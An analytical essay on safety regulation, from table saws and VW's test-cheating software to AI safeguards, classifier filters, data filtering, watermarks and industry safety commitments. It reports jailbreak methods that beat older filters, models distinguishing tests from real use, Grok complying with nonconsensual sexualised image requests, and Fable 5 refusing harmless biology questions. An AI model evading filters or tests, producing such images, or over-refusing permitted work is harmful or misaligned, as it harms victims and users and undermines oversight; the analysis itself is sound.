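The rule passes all these tests, though the last only narrowly. It might fail that one if the new guards really had cut injuries sevenfold, because much less harm would be left to prevent. The CPSC conceded that the net benefit could then be slightly negative. *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule*, a page by the Power Tool Institute, the toolmakers' association, cites an outside review that credited the new guards with reducing injuries, assumed higher costs and found a net loss of $388.3 million a year.

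### The case against the rule

The CPSC expected the rule to raise the price of the cheapest table saws from about $130 to $400 or more, and thought sales could fall by 17 to 50 percent. Some people who could not afford a new saw would keep an old one. Others might mount a hand-held circular saw upside down under a board, which is more dangerous than any table saw in a shop. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2024), which represents small businesses within the federal government, warned that most small manufacturers would leave the market.

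Patents made the cost harder to predict. SawStop held about 100 of them, and in 2017 it got a trade tribunal to block imports of a rival saw from the German manufacturer Bosch. In February 2024 SawStop offered to give up one important patent if the rule took effect. Three months later it sued Felder, an Austrian company whose system the CPSC had cited as evidence that competitors could develop their own. In *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024), the two commissioners concluded that SawStop intended to be a "gatekeeper" and that the rule would cost consumers far more than the agency had been told. Feldman was running the CPSC when it withdrew the rule, and the agency lists preventing a table saw monopoly among its achievements (CPSC, 2026).

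The other main objection was that buyers should decide for themselves. Mohorovic (2017) argues in *Statement of Commissioner Joseph P. Mohorovic on the Commission’s Proposed Mandatory Rule* that few hazards are more obvious than a spinning blade. He also argues that saws with brakes were already on sale and that most customers had chosen not to pay for them. Adler replies that knowing a blade can cut is different from knowing how likely an injury is. He adds that insurers, taxpayers and others bear about $1 billion of the annual cost.

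The CPSC's figures imply about one treated injury a year for every 180 bench saws, the small portable type that makes up most sales, or one for every 18 saws over a ten-year life. A brake would prevent roughly $3,150 of harm per saw, of which the owner and family would bear perhaps $2,400. It would cost them $311 to $769, including replacement parts but not royalties. The average owner would therefore gain from a brake even without counting the harm to others, and people who refuse one are probably underestimating the danger. But someone who uses a saw a tenth as much as average would save only about $240 and could sensibly decline. A rule for all saws would make such people pay more for a brake than it is worth to them. The agency considered requiring each manufacturer to offer at least one model with a brake, but thought this would leave many injuries unaddressed.

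The Power Tool Institute also claims that SawStop's users take less care. It calculates from the company's data that they touch the blade nearly five times as often as other users. The comparison may be misleading, because busy professional workshops, which make many more cuts, are more likely to buy an expensive saw. Even if the brake caused a fivefold increase in contacts, preventing 90 percent of the harm from each one would still halve the total harm.

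Cost and competition were good reasons to change the rule or postpone it until important patents expired, but weaker reasons to abandon it. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings That Do* (2025) cites costs, choice and competition in general terms but gives no new estimate for table saws. Buyers can still choose a saw with a brake, and ENR's *Safety Commission Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Rule* reports that major contractors widely require one. Those companies pay when an employee loses a finger. A hobbyist would pay about $900 for the cheapest SawStop. Felder now sells a saw in the United States that lowers its blade without damaging it, but prices start at $14,998, according to Woodshop News' *Felder Brings K 700 PCS Sliding Table Saw to U.S. Market*.

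### What a regulator needs to know

A requirement to use the modular guard is a design standard, which prescribes the method, while the 3.5-millimetre limit is a performance standard, which sets the result and leaves the method open. A technology-forcing rule is usually a performance standard that no product can yet meet at an acceptable price, with a deadline for industry to meet it.

| Type of rule | What the regulator must know | How it tends to fail |
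|---|---|---|
| Design standard | Which device works best | Better devices appear and the rule forbids them |
| Performance standard | Which result matters and how to test for it | Products pass the test but do badly in use |
| Technology-forcing rule | Also what industry could achieve by the deadline | The deadline is impossible, or nobody believes it |

A design standard is the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can see whether the device is there. It suits equipment that has to be compatible, such as railway couplers. A performance standard lets companies look for cheaper solutions, but this helps only if they are free to use them. The Power Tool Institute argued that if SawStop's patents covered every practical way of meeting the 3.5-millimetre limit, the rule would in effect prescribe SawStop's design. A loosely written performance standard can also allow poor solutions, as the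 American airbag rule did by accepting automatic belts that owners could detach.

The best-known technology-forcing law is the Clean Air Act of 1970. Congress required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel by the 1975 model year, and 90 percent less nitrogen oxides by 1976. It set these targets to protect public health, without evidence that carmakers could meet them. A manufacturer that sold cars over the limit faced a fine of up to $10,000 per car.

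Manufacturers know more than a regulator about what they can build, and they gain from saying that a target is impossible. American carmakers said this about the 1975 emissions limits, but then Honda, a much smaller company, built an engine that met them without any device to clean the exhaust. That weakened the American carmakers' claim, although Honda's cars were small and the same solution was harder to apply to large American ones.

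The threat behind the law was also less credible than it looked, because no government wanted to shut down the car industry. In 1973 a federal appeals court told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to reconsider its refusal to give carmakers more time, partly because the court thought that wrongly refusing a delay could do more damage than wrongly granting one. The agency then granted a one-year delay, and Congress postponed the limits again in 1974 and 1977. New cars did not meet the original targets for unburnt fuel and carbon monoxide until the early 1980s, or the target for nitrogen oxides until the 1990s.

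The law still changed cars quickly. Most 1975 models had a catalytic converter, a device that turns harmful exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Lead in petrol ruins converters, so the EPA also made large filling stations sell unleaded fuel, which no carmaker could have arranged alone. The law's deadlines were not met, but it achieved large reductions in emissions within about ten years. It helped that chemists already understood the basic process. A deadline can speed up engineering, but setting one is risky if nobody knows what kind of solution would work.

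### When a firm obeys

A rule on the books changes nothing if firms find it cheaper to ignore it. The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in 1968. A firm that looks only at cost complies when

cost of complying < chance of detection × penalty

Suppose complying with a rule costs a firm $1 million, inspectors catch 5 percent of violators, and the penalty is $10 million. The expected penalty is 5 percent of $10 million, or $500,000. The firm saves $500,000 on average by breaking the rule, even though the penalty is ten times the cost of complying.

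The government can change this by raising the chance of detection above 10 percent or the penalty above $20 million. Raising the penalty seems cheaper because it needs no extra inspectors, but it has little effect on a firm that cannot pay it. If the firm has only $15 million, the expected penalty is at most $750,000, and breaking the rule still pays. Courts may also hesitate to impose a fine that seems disproportionate. Better detection also works on poor firms, up to a point, and it lets the government correct the problem before someone is hurt.

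The calculation leaves out several things that make firms more likely to comply. Customers may leave a company that breaks safety rules, managers may fear prison, and many people obey the law because it is the law. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why American firms mostly followed pollution rules although inspections were rare and fines were small. He showed that an agency with few inspectors can get more compliance by watching past offenders closely and mostly leaving firms with good records alone, because firms then comply partly to avoid frequent inspections.

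A government can also require permission before a product is sold or used. The firm then has to show that it complies, and inspectors do not have to find the firm first. A firm that fails cannot do business, a penalty that takes effect immediately and requires no trial. Requiring permission only helps if the inspection actually checks whether the firm complies.

### Two laws on steamboat boilers

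Steamboats carried much of America's traffic in the early nineteenth century, and their boilers often exploded. A federal count in 1848 found that 233 explosions since 1816 had killed 2,562 people. Congress passed its first law on the subject in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852:

| | 1838 | 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the inspectors | Federal judges, when an owner applied | The president chose nine supervisors, and federal officials chose the local inspectors |
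| Who paid them | The owner, $5 for each inspection | The government, by salary |
| How they tested boilers | The law did not specify | With water at one and a half times the working pressure |
| Control over crews | Owners had to hire skilled engineers | Inspectors licensed engineers and pilots and could revoke the licence |

Under the 1838 law, an inspector needed no particular qualification and had no standard by which to fail a boiler. The person who wanted the certificate paid his fee, so a strict inspector could expect less work. The law made an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but that helped only after people had died. From 1841 to 1848, about 70 explosions killed some 625 people, or 78 a year, the same as the average for the whole period since 1816. Traffic had grown a great deal, so each trip had probably become safer, but the law had not solved the problem. Shortly before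 Congress acted again, seven disasters killed nearly 700 people in eight months.

The 1852 law gave inspectors a definite test for boilers and the power to keep a boat or an engineer from working. The test used water, which is much safer than steam because it hardly expands when a boiler cracks. The law also capped boiler pressure and made manufacturers stamp the iron plates so that investigators could trace bad metal. The supervisors met every year to compare what they had learned and revise their rules.

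In the years after the law took effect, boiler explosions killed well under half as many people as in the years before. This comparison somewhat overstates the law's effect, because Congress acted after an unusually bad period, when some improvement was likely anyway, and railways were starting to take passengers from the boats. But the earlier law had brought no such drop, and the two laws differed mainly in the inspectors' independence and powers.

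The new system did not cover boats that carried only freight, and inspectors could not watch a boat between visits. In April 1865 the *Sultana* left Vicksburg, Mississippi, with a hastily patched boiler and more than 2,000 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prisons. The boat's legal limit was 376. Its boilers exploded near Memphis, and more than 1,100 people died.

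### Volkswagen's part-time emission controls

A modern car, unlike a boiler, can detect when it is being inspected. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with equipment to reduce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The company also installed software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. The software let the emissions controls work fully during the test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

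Every Volkswagen diesel in the emissions scandal had pollution-control equipment, but it hardly ever ran properly. Running it fully would have used more fuel and worn out other parts sooner. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017, it admitted that its engineers had used software to cheat emissions tests because they could not design an engine that met the American limits and also sold well.

Road tests exposed the fraud, rather than repeats of the regulators' own test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to run them on diesel cars. It expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. In 2014 the engineers reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and offered a software update that did not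 solve the problem. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators had threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models.

The emissions scandal cost Volkswagen more than $20 billion in the United States, or over $34,000 for each of about 580,000 cars. If controls that met the standard would have cost $1,000 a car, a 3 percent chance of detection would have been enough to make cheating more expensive than complying, on average. Volkswagen's managers presumably thought the chance was lower or expected a smaller penalty. They had some reason to expect a smaller one, because in 1998 seven makers of lorry engines settled similar accusations about 1.3 million engines for civil penalties of $83.4 million, or $64 an engine, although they also had to spend much more on cleaner engines.

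Larger fines would have solved only part of the problem, because the test was so predictable that a manufacturer could pass it without meeting its purpose. The European Union has since added tests on public roads with portable equipment. Regulators can also vary the test without warning and check cars bought from ordinary owners.

### Capture, delay and outdated rules

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out competitors. A rule may be worth millions to a few firms and cost each consumer only a few dollars, so only the firms lobby. Capture can also happen without anyone planning it, if officials depend on the industry for information or hope to work there later.

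Companies on both sides of the table saw dispute had a financial interest in the outcome. Manufacturers that would have had to redesign their saws helped vote down the voluntary standard, while SawStop stood to collect royalties from its competitors if the government required brakes. Neither interest determines whether the rule was a good one. The CPSC's position changed with its members, which suggests that politics influenced its decisions more than capture did.

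The remedies depend on how the industry gets its influence. The 1852 steamboat law stopped owners from paying inspectors directly. Governments can make officials wait before taking a job in the industry, pay for independent research, and give consumers' representatives a vote on committees that write standards. Courts can require an agency to explain its decision, as the Supreme Court did over airbags. If a company cannot meet certain Clean Air Act limits without someone else's patented invention, a court can order the owner to license it on reasonable terms, a remedy the CPSC lacked.

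A simpler remedy for delay is a deadline in the law, like the ones Congress set for car exhaust. The CPSC instead had to prove its case from the beginning, and each new study gave opponents something else to dispute. A deadline works better when missing it has a consequence. In 1984 Congress banned the burial of untreated hazardous waste from certain dates unless the EPA had issued treatment rules by then, so companies that disliked the ban had a reason to want the agency to finish. But a rushed agency makes more mistakes, and a mistake in a mandate affects everyone it covers.

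A rule can also last too long. From 1940, American cars had to have sealed headlamps of a standard size. This made replacements cheap and easy to find, but for decades it kept out better European lamps. Regulators allowed lamps with replaceable bulbs in 1983. The rule still recognised only separate high and low beams, so headlamps that dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle an oncoming driver were not allowed until 2022, nine years after Toyota asked for permission.

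Performance standards reduce this problem but do not remove it, because the test can become outdated too. A rule can let a company use a different device if the company proves it is at least as safe. The rule can also require the agency to review it every few years, or expire unless renewed. Reviewers then need to find out why a rule seems unnecessary. When the CPSC dropped the table saw proposal, it also moved to rescind a 1950s requirement for refrigerators, on the grounds that nobody had made the models in question for over 50 years. Congress had required doors that open from within because children were suffocating in refrigerators that latched from the outside. Manufacturers switched to magnetic seals, so the dangerous models may have disappeared partly because of the rule.

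## AI safeguards: what they cost and who uses them

AI developers still decide for themselves which safeguards most of their models get, and with every safeguard they give up some money, time or performance. This loss is called the alignment tax. A safety check uses computing power on each request. Removing dangerous skills from a model can also remove useful ones, and a filter turns away some people who meant no harm. Testing delays a release, and building safeguards takes up time that engineers could spend on products.

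The computing cost of safeguards can fall quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes filters that raised the cost of running a model by 23.7 percent and refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary conversations. Anthropic puts the extra computing cost of the next version, announced a year later, at about 1 percent. For a company that spends $10 billion a year running its models, filtering would cost about $100 million a year instead of $2.37 billion.

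The costs of staff time and delay are harder to estimate. The paper on the newer filters has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, who could have been working on something else. In Gan's model of three racing labs, a lab that ran a two-week safety test would lose more than 1 percent of its stake, even if the test found nothing.

### How a developer chooses among safeguards

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even when nobody can trust them, describes a simple model of these choices in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In this model, a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and uses this "safety budget" on the measures that remove the most risk for the usefulness lost.

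Suppose safeguard A reduces a model's usefulness by 1 percent and removes 10 percent of the risk. B reduces usefulness by 2 percent and removes 12 percent of the risk, C reduces it by 1 percent and removes 2 percent, and the effects add up. A developer willing to lose 1 percent of usefulness would choose A. One willing to lose 3 percent would choose A and B, which together remove 22 percent of the risk. If researchers halved B's effect on usefulness, the same two safeguards would reduce usefulness by only 2 percent. People who want more safety can therefore work on safeguards that reduce usefulness less, or on getting developers to accept a larger loss.

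This account fits a developer that shares the safety researchers' worries but feels unable to slow down, perhaps because a reckless competitor is a year behind. It also fits a less worried company that will make limited concessions, for instance to valuable employees who might quit. Those employees can choose which concessions to ask for, and they know enough to ask for A.

This account fails when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities. If C satisfies regulators, the public or badly informed staff, the developer buys C, even though it removes only a fifth as much risk as A for the same price. Making B cheaper then has no effect. Whether a company adopts a measure depends more on how easily outsiders can understand, demand and check it than on its price. Redwood Research thinks these cases may be more important.

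A legal limit on total risk would in theory bring back the efficient choice, but Redwood doubts this will happen. It expects companies to impose something like a 10 or 20 percent risk of an AI takeover each year, which no regulator would knowingly approve, so any official assessment below the limit would probably be wrong. The argument depends on that forecast, because if the real risk were far lower, a government could set a limit and hold companies to it.

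### Filters on requests and answers

A filter is usually a smaller AI model that reads users' requests and the main model's answers, and blocks material such as instructions for making a weapon. Attackers try to get past it with jailbreaks, which disguise a forbidden request. Anthropic's older system had one filter for requests and another for answers. Attackers beat it by splitting a question into pieces scattered through a computer program, or by having the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings".

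*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that checks the request and the answer together, in two steps. A probe, a simple calculation on numbers the main model has already produced while writing, checks all traffic with almost no extra computation. It sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a filter that needs more computation, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block. In a month's trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 percent of requests.

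Testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking this system, in 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, and no method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The older system had shown 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. The comparison is not conclusive, because a filter as weak as the old one would show at most one weakness in 198,000 attempts about 12 percent of the time. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

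A successful jailbreak can make the model less capable. Two attacks of the kind that beat the older filters cut a model's score on a difficult science test from 74 percent to 49 percent in one case and 32 percent in the other. Someone who gets past the filter may therefore get much worse advice, although a better attack might reduce the model's capability less.

The drop in false alarms is also smaller than it appears from the headline figures. The 0.38 percent represents about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Cunningham and colleagues found that the older type of filter refused only 0.073 percent of real traffic.

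A low average rate of false alarms can hide frequent refusals for one group of users. If biology made up 1 percent of requests and all the false alarms fell there, an overall rate of 0.05 percent would mean refusing one biology question in 20. Anthropic's Fable 5 model, released in June 2026, had much broader filters. Anthropic knew that these filters would send many legitimate biology questions to a less capable model, and accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. In July, users complained that Fable 5 would not explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026).

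Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules, and in August it released a version that diverted about 85 percent fewer biology requests in testing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reports that questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 could not be used for some drug research. Anthropic acknowledged that a new filter against hacking also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

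Filtering came to need less computing, but Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin for a more capable model, which burdened biologists and programmers. Those users could at least see that the safeguards were affecting them. Anthropic had hidden another set of Fable 5's safeguards, which limited the model's help with building advanced AI, until users objected. Fortune (2026) reported that the company then apologised and made them visible.

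Anthropic runs filters on every request to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. OpenAI has used a comparable system, in which a fast filter picks out requests about biology and a better filter examines them.

### Grok and the filter that came afterwards

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that the chatbot had produced about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

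On January 9, 2026, X limited Grok image requests on the network to paying subscribers, who could still use it for the same abuse. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following two days. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on January 12 that could end in a fine of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue, and California's attorney general opened another on January 14. The same day, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The European Commission began its own investigation on January 26.

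The fix was incomplete. Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and their colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same requests.

Those refusals show that a working safeguard existed and that large competitors could afford it. xAI also knew how to build filters, since its August 2025 documentation for Grok 4 described some against biological and chemical weapons. Cost and ignorance therefore explain little here. The company had promoted its looser limits on sexual content to attract customers, and the customers who requested the pictures were mostly not the people shown in them.

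Regulators got xAI to act within about two weeks, before any of them had fined it. But they and the public could see only what Grok posted on X, and the number of images fell there. The reporters got their images by asking the chatbot privately. Based on Redwood's account, this is what one would expect from a company trying to satisfy outsiders.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

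A filter works only while the developer runs the model. Some companies publish a model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it on their own computers. A user who downloads them can leave the filter out. The developer can instead remove hazardous documents before training, so the model never learns from them.

Filtering training data can work well for specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of small models. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the total computing power and did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the removed material, but they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. OpenAI applied a similar filter to the training data of the open-weight models it published in 2025.

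Hacking ability is harder to remove, because it builds on ordinary programming. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to remove it from Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it launched in October 2026. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot had traced the model's growing hacking ability to security material in its general training data and security problems among its practice tasks. The company removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

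Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software. The model received the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
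| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But further training had raised the score 57 points above Kimi K3's, and the removal reversed only a sixth of that gain. Kimi K3 had been available since at least July, so at that rate of improvement, the removal undid roughly two weeks of progress.

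Filtering gave even less protection against an attacker who can choose between models. DeepSeek's model already solved 85.7 percent of the tasks. Releasing the unfiltered Kimi would have raised the best score among these open models by 4.8 points, while releasing the filtered one did not raise it. On this test, then, Moonshot's filtering kept the best score available to an attacker at most 4.8 points lower. If DeepSeek had also filtered its model, both companies' efforts would have given more protection.

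Moonshot set itself a different standard, which was not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, and the strongest closed models were still better at hacking. This comparison understates the risk of open models, because the developer of a closed model can watch for hackers, cut them off and improve its filters, while Moonshot can't do this for a copy on someone else's computer.

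Filtering probably did little harm to ordinary users. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, although the unfiltered version might have scored higher. People who look for software flaws so they can repair them also lose some help. Moonshot itself argues that open models are useful for checking old software that seldom gets a security review.

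Maier considers such before-and-after figures rare and suggests asking other developers for them. Without them, a company can truthfully announce that it removed dangerous data even if the removal achieved almost nothing.

### Marks that identify AI-made content

Developers can mark an image by hiding a pattern in its pixels or by attaching a signed label that records where it came from. The label is easy to read, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it. Text has no pixels, so developers have to mark it through the choice of words.

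In a method published by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, a secret rule divides the vocabulary in two before each word, and the software nudges the model towards the favoured half. Somebody who knows the rule counts the favoured words. With half the vocabulary favoured, an unmarked text of *n* words should contain about *n*/2 of them, and the strength of the evidence for a mark is

z = (favoured words − n/2) / √(n/4)

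If 130 of a text's 200 words are ones the watermark favours, the z-score is 4.2, which would happen by chance in about one in 90,000 unmarked texts. The same proportion in a 50-word message gives a z-score of 2.1, which would happen by chance about once in 60. A teacher who used 2.1 as the threshold for thousands of short answers would accuse many innocent students. The watermark also becomes weaker if someone has another model reword the text.

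Watermarking can have a negligible effect on quality. Google DeepMind tested its own watermarking system, SynthID, on nearly 20 million Gemini answers and reported in 2024 that users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. Google uses SynthID for text, images, audio and video, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits it with strong watermark protection. OpenAI attaches signed labels to its images. Chinese developers have had to label AI-made content since September 2025.

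The larger cost may be lost customers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had developed a text watermark that was 99.9 percent effective on long enough passages but had held it back for about a year. In a survey of ChatGPT users, nearly 30 percent said they would use it less if it marked its text and a competitor did not. OpenAI also gave reasons unrelated to revenue, including that rewording could easily remove the mark and that watermarking might stigmatize people who use AI to write in a second language.

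The benefit of marking AI output, like that of screening synthetic DNA, depends on whether other suppliers do it too. A mark is good evidence that AI made something, but a missing mark means little as long as people can use models that don't leave one, which the people most determined to deceive will do.

### Outside testing before release

A developer that tests its own model also wants to sell it. Outside testers, such as government institutes, specialised companies and independent researchers, can look for dangerous abilities and try to break the safeguards, and they have less to gain from a good result. Their tests make a model safer only if the developer fixes what they find, delays the release or restricts who can use the model.

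The British and American government institutes examined Kimi K3 in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, higher than any earlier open-weight model. It trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, but its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Governments and software companies could learn from the assessment what to prepare for, but the testers could not withdraw a model that people had downloaded.

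Closed models give testers more influence. The American institute tested Fable 5's original and replacement safeguards against hacking and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. Testers can also miss problems. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over.

Testing is cheap compared with building a frontier model. The 1,736 hours spent attacking Anthropic's filters equal about 43 working weeks for one person, or a little over two weeks for a team of 20. Those two weeks may matter more than the testers' wages to a company competing to launch first. The developer also has to give the testers access and help, and risks leaks before the launch.

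The largest developers use outside testing much more than the others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's index, where half the indicators concern outside scrutiny. OpenAI did best, partly because it works with a variety of outside testers. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, got an F.

### Grading the companies

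The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. For its Summer 2026 index, it gathered evidence up to June 3 on nine companies and 37 indicators, from bug bounties to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. They used fixed standards and chose for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas. An A is worth 4 points and an F nothing. The table shows the overall results and three of the areas:

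| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | C− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D− | F |
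| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Anthropic scored eight times as high as Mistral, although both sell general-purpose models in the same market, so competition alone doesn't determine how careful a company is. Location doesn't either, since the three failing companies are American, Chinese and French. xAI fell from fourth place in the previous edition to seventh. Even the best companies did badly on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

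The grades measure openness as well as safety. The experts relied mainly on public documents and a questionnaire, and the five companies that returned the questionnaire are the top five. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also let companies report good practices that outsiders couldn't see. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often can't tell whether a company does little or just discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are true. It couldn't assess how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose this.

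The grades also depend on the choice of indicators. One is whether a company has endorsed a call the institute organised in 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A company could run excellent safeguards and still disagree with that call. Readers also can't see how far the experts disagreed, because their individual grades are confidential. The 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba is meaningless, but the wide gap between Anthropic and xAI probably reflects a real difference, especially given the Grok images.

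### When non-use is evidence of bad incentives

A missing safeguard is stronger evidence that a developer is careless if the safeguard is known to work. Suppose careful developers adopt 90 percent of proven safeguards and 50 percent of doubtful ones, while careless developers adopt 30 percent of proven safeguards and 20 percent of doubtful ones. A proven safeguard is then missing at 70 percent of careless developers and 10 percent of careful ones, a ratio of seven to one. For a doubtful safeguard, the figures are 80 and 50 percent, a ratio of 1.6 to one.

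Blocking sexualised pictures of real people is a proven safeguard, and xAI's failure to do it is strong evidence of bad incentives. The evidence is nearly as good for filters that block requests for help with weapons, when the developer runs the model itself. These filters stop most attackers and add only about 1 percent to the computing required. A company therefore has little excuse for leaving them off a model that could give serious help, though leaving them off may be reasonable if the model is too weak to help.

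There is good evidence for removing specialised biology from training data, but only weak evidence for removing hacking material. A developer of open models that declined to copy Moonshot could fairly argue that removing hacking data would deprive defenders of some help and hardly slow an attacker. It would be harder for that developer to justify leaving weapons biology in the data. Outside testing reliably uncovers problems, but its effect on risk depends on how the developer responds, and few companies document their responses well enough for anyone to measure that effect.

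OpenAI's text watermark is the hardest of these cases to judge. It worked on long, unaltered passages but failed when people deliberately reworded them. That weakness was a sound reason for doubt, but OpenAI also feared losing users to a competitor without a watermark, which is the kind of incentive that keeps good safeguards off the market. An outsider cannot tell which reason was decisive.

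## Promises and laws on frontier AI

OpenAI could withhold its text watermark because no law required it to release one. For the gravest dangers, the leading AI companies have written their own rules, called safety frameworks. These are published policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months.

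*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses the term "if-then commitment" for a policy in which a company names a danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, and a threshold, such as a model that could guide someone with basic training through the work. The company then tests its new models. If one reaches the threshold, the company must put certain safeguards in place before releasing it, and under some frameworks before training it further. This lets a company choose safeguards before it has a finished product to sell, and avoids requiring precautions that weaker models don't need. But the company also picks the dangers, sets the thresholds, runs the tests and can rewrite the policy.

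### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia promised to publish frameworks for managing the risks of their AI models. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would decide which risks it considered intolerable. It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the level it had set, but there was no penalty for breaking these commitments.

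Governments already had some reason for doubt. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had still not given the British government's testers that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments by February 2025, when the frameworks were due. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks later that year, so eight of the 20 signatories had not published one. Another 17 companies, all Chinese and including DeepSeek, had signed similar commitments in China, according to a commentary quoted in Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek*.

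### Grading the promises

In 2023 the White House had collected an earlier set of promises, including ones on outside testing, the security of model weights and the marking of AI-made content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the eight promises into a detailed scoring sheet and graded 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was a little over 50 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, all scored at least 60 percent.

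The companies scored worst on protecting their model weights from theft, with an average of 17 percent and zero for 11 of the 16. Some of those 11 may have protected their weights, because the researchers could credit only what a company had published, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences. The Future of Life Institute's safety index had the same limitation. The researchers also found many of the promises so vague that it was unclear what would count as keeping them. Their main criticism was that the White House had created no way to monitor the companies or to tell the public how they were doing.

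Another way to judge a promise is to read closely what it obliges a company to do. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) did this with the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025. They sorted its provisions by whether each one allows, encourages, requests or demands an action. They also compared its coverage with 24 categories of AI risk from the research literature.

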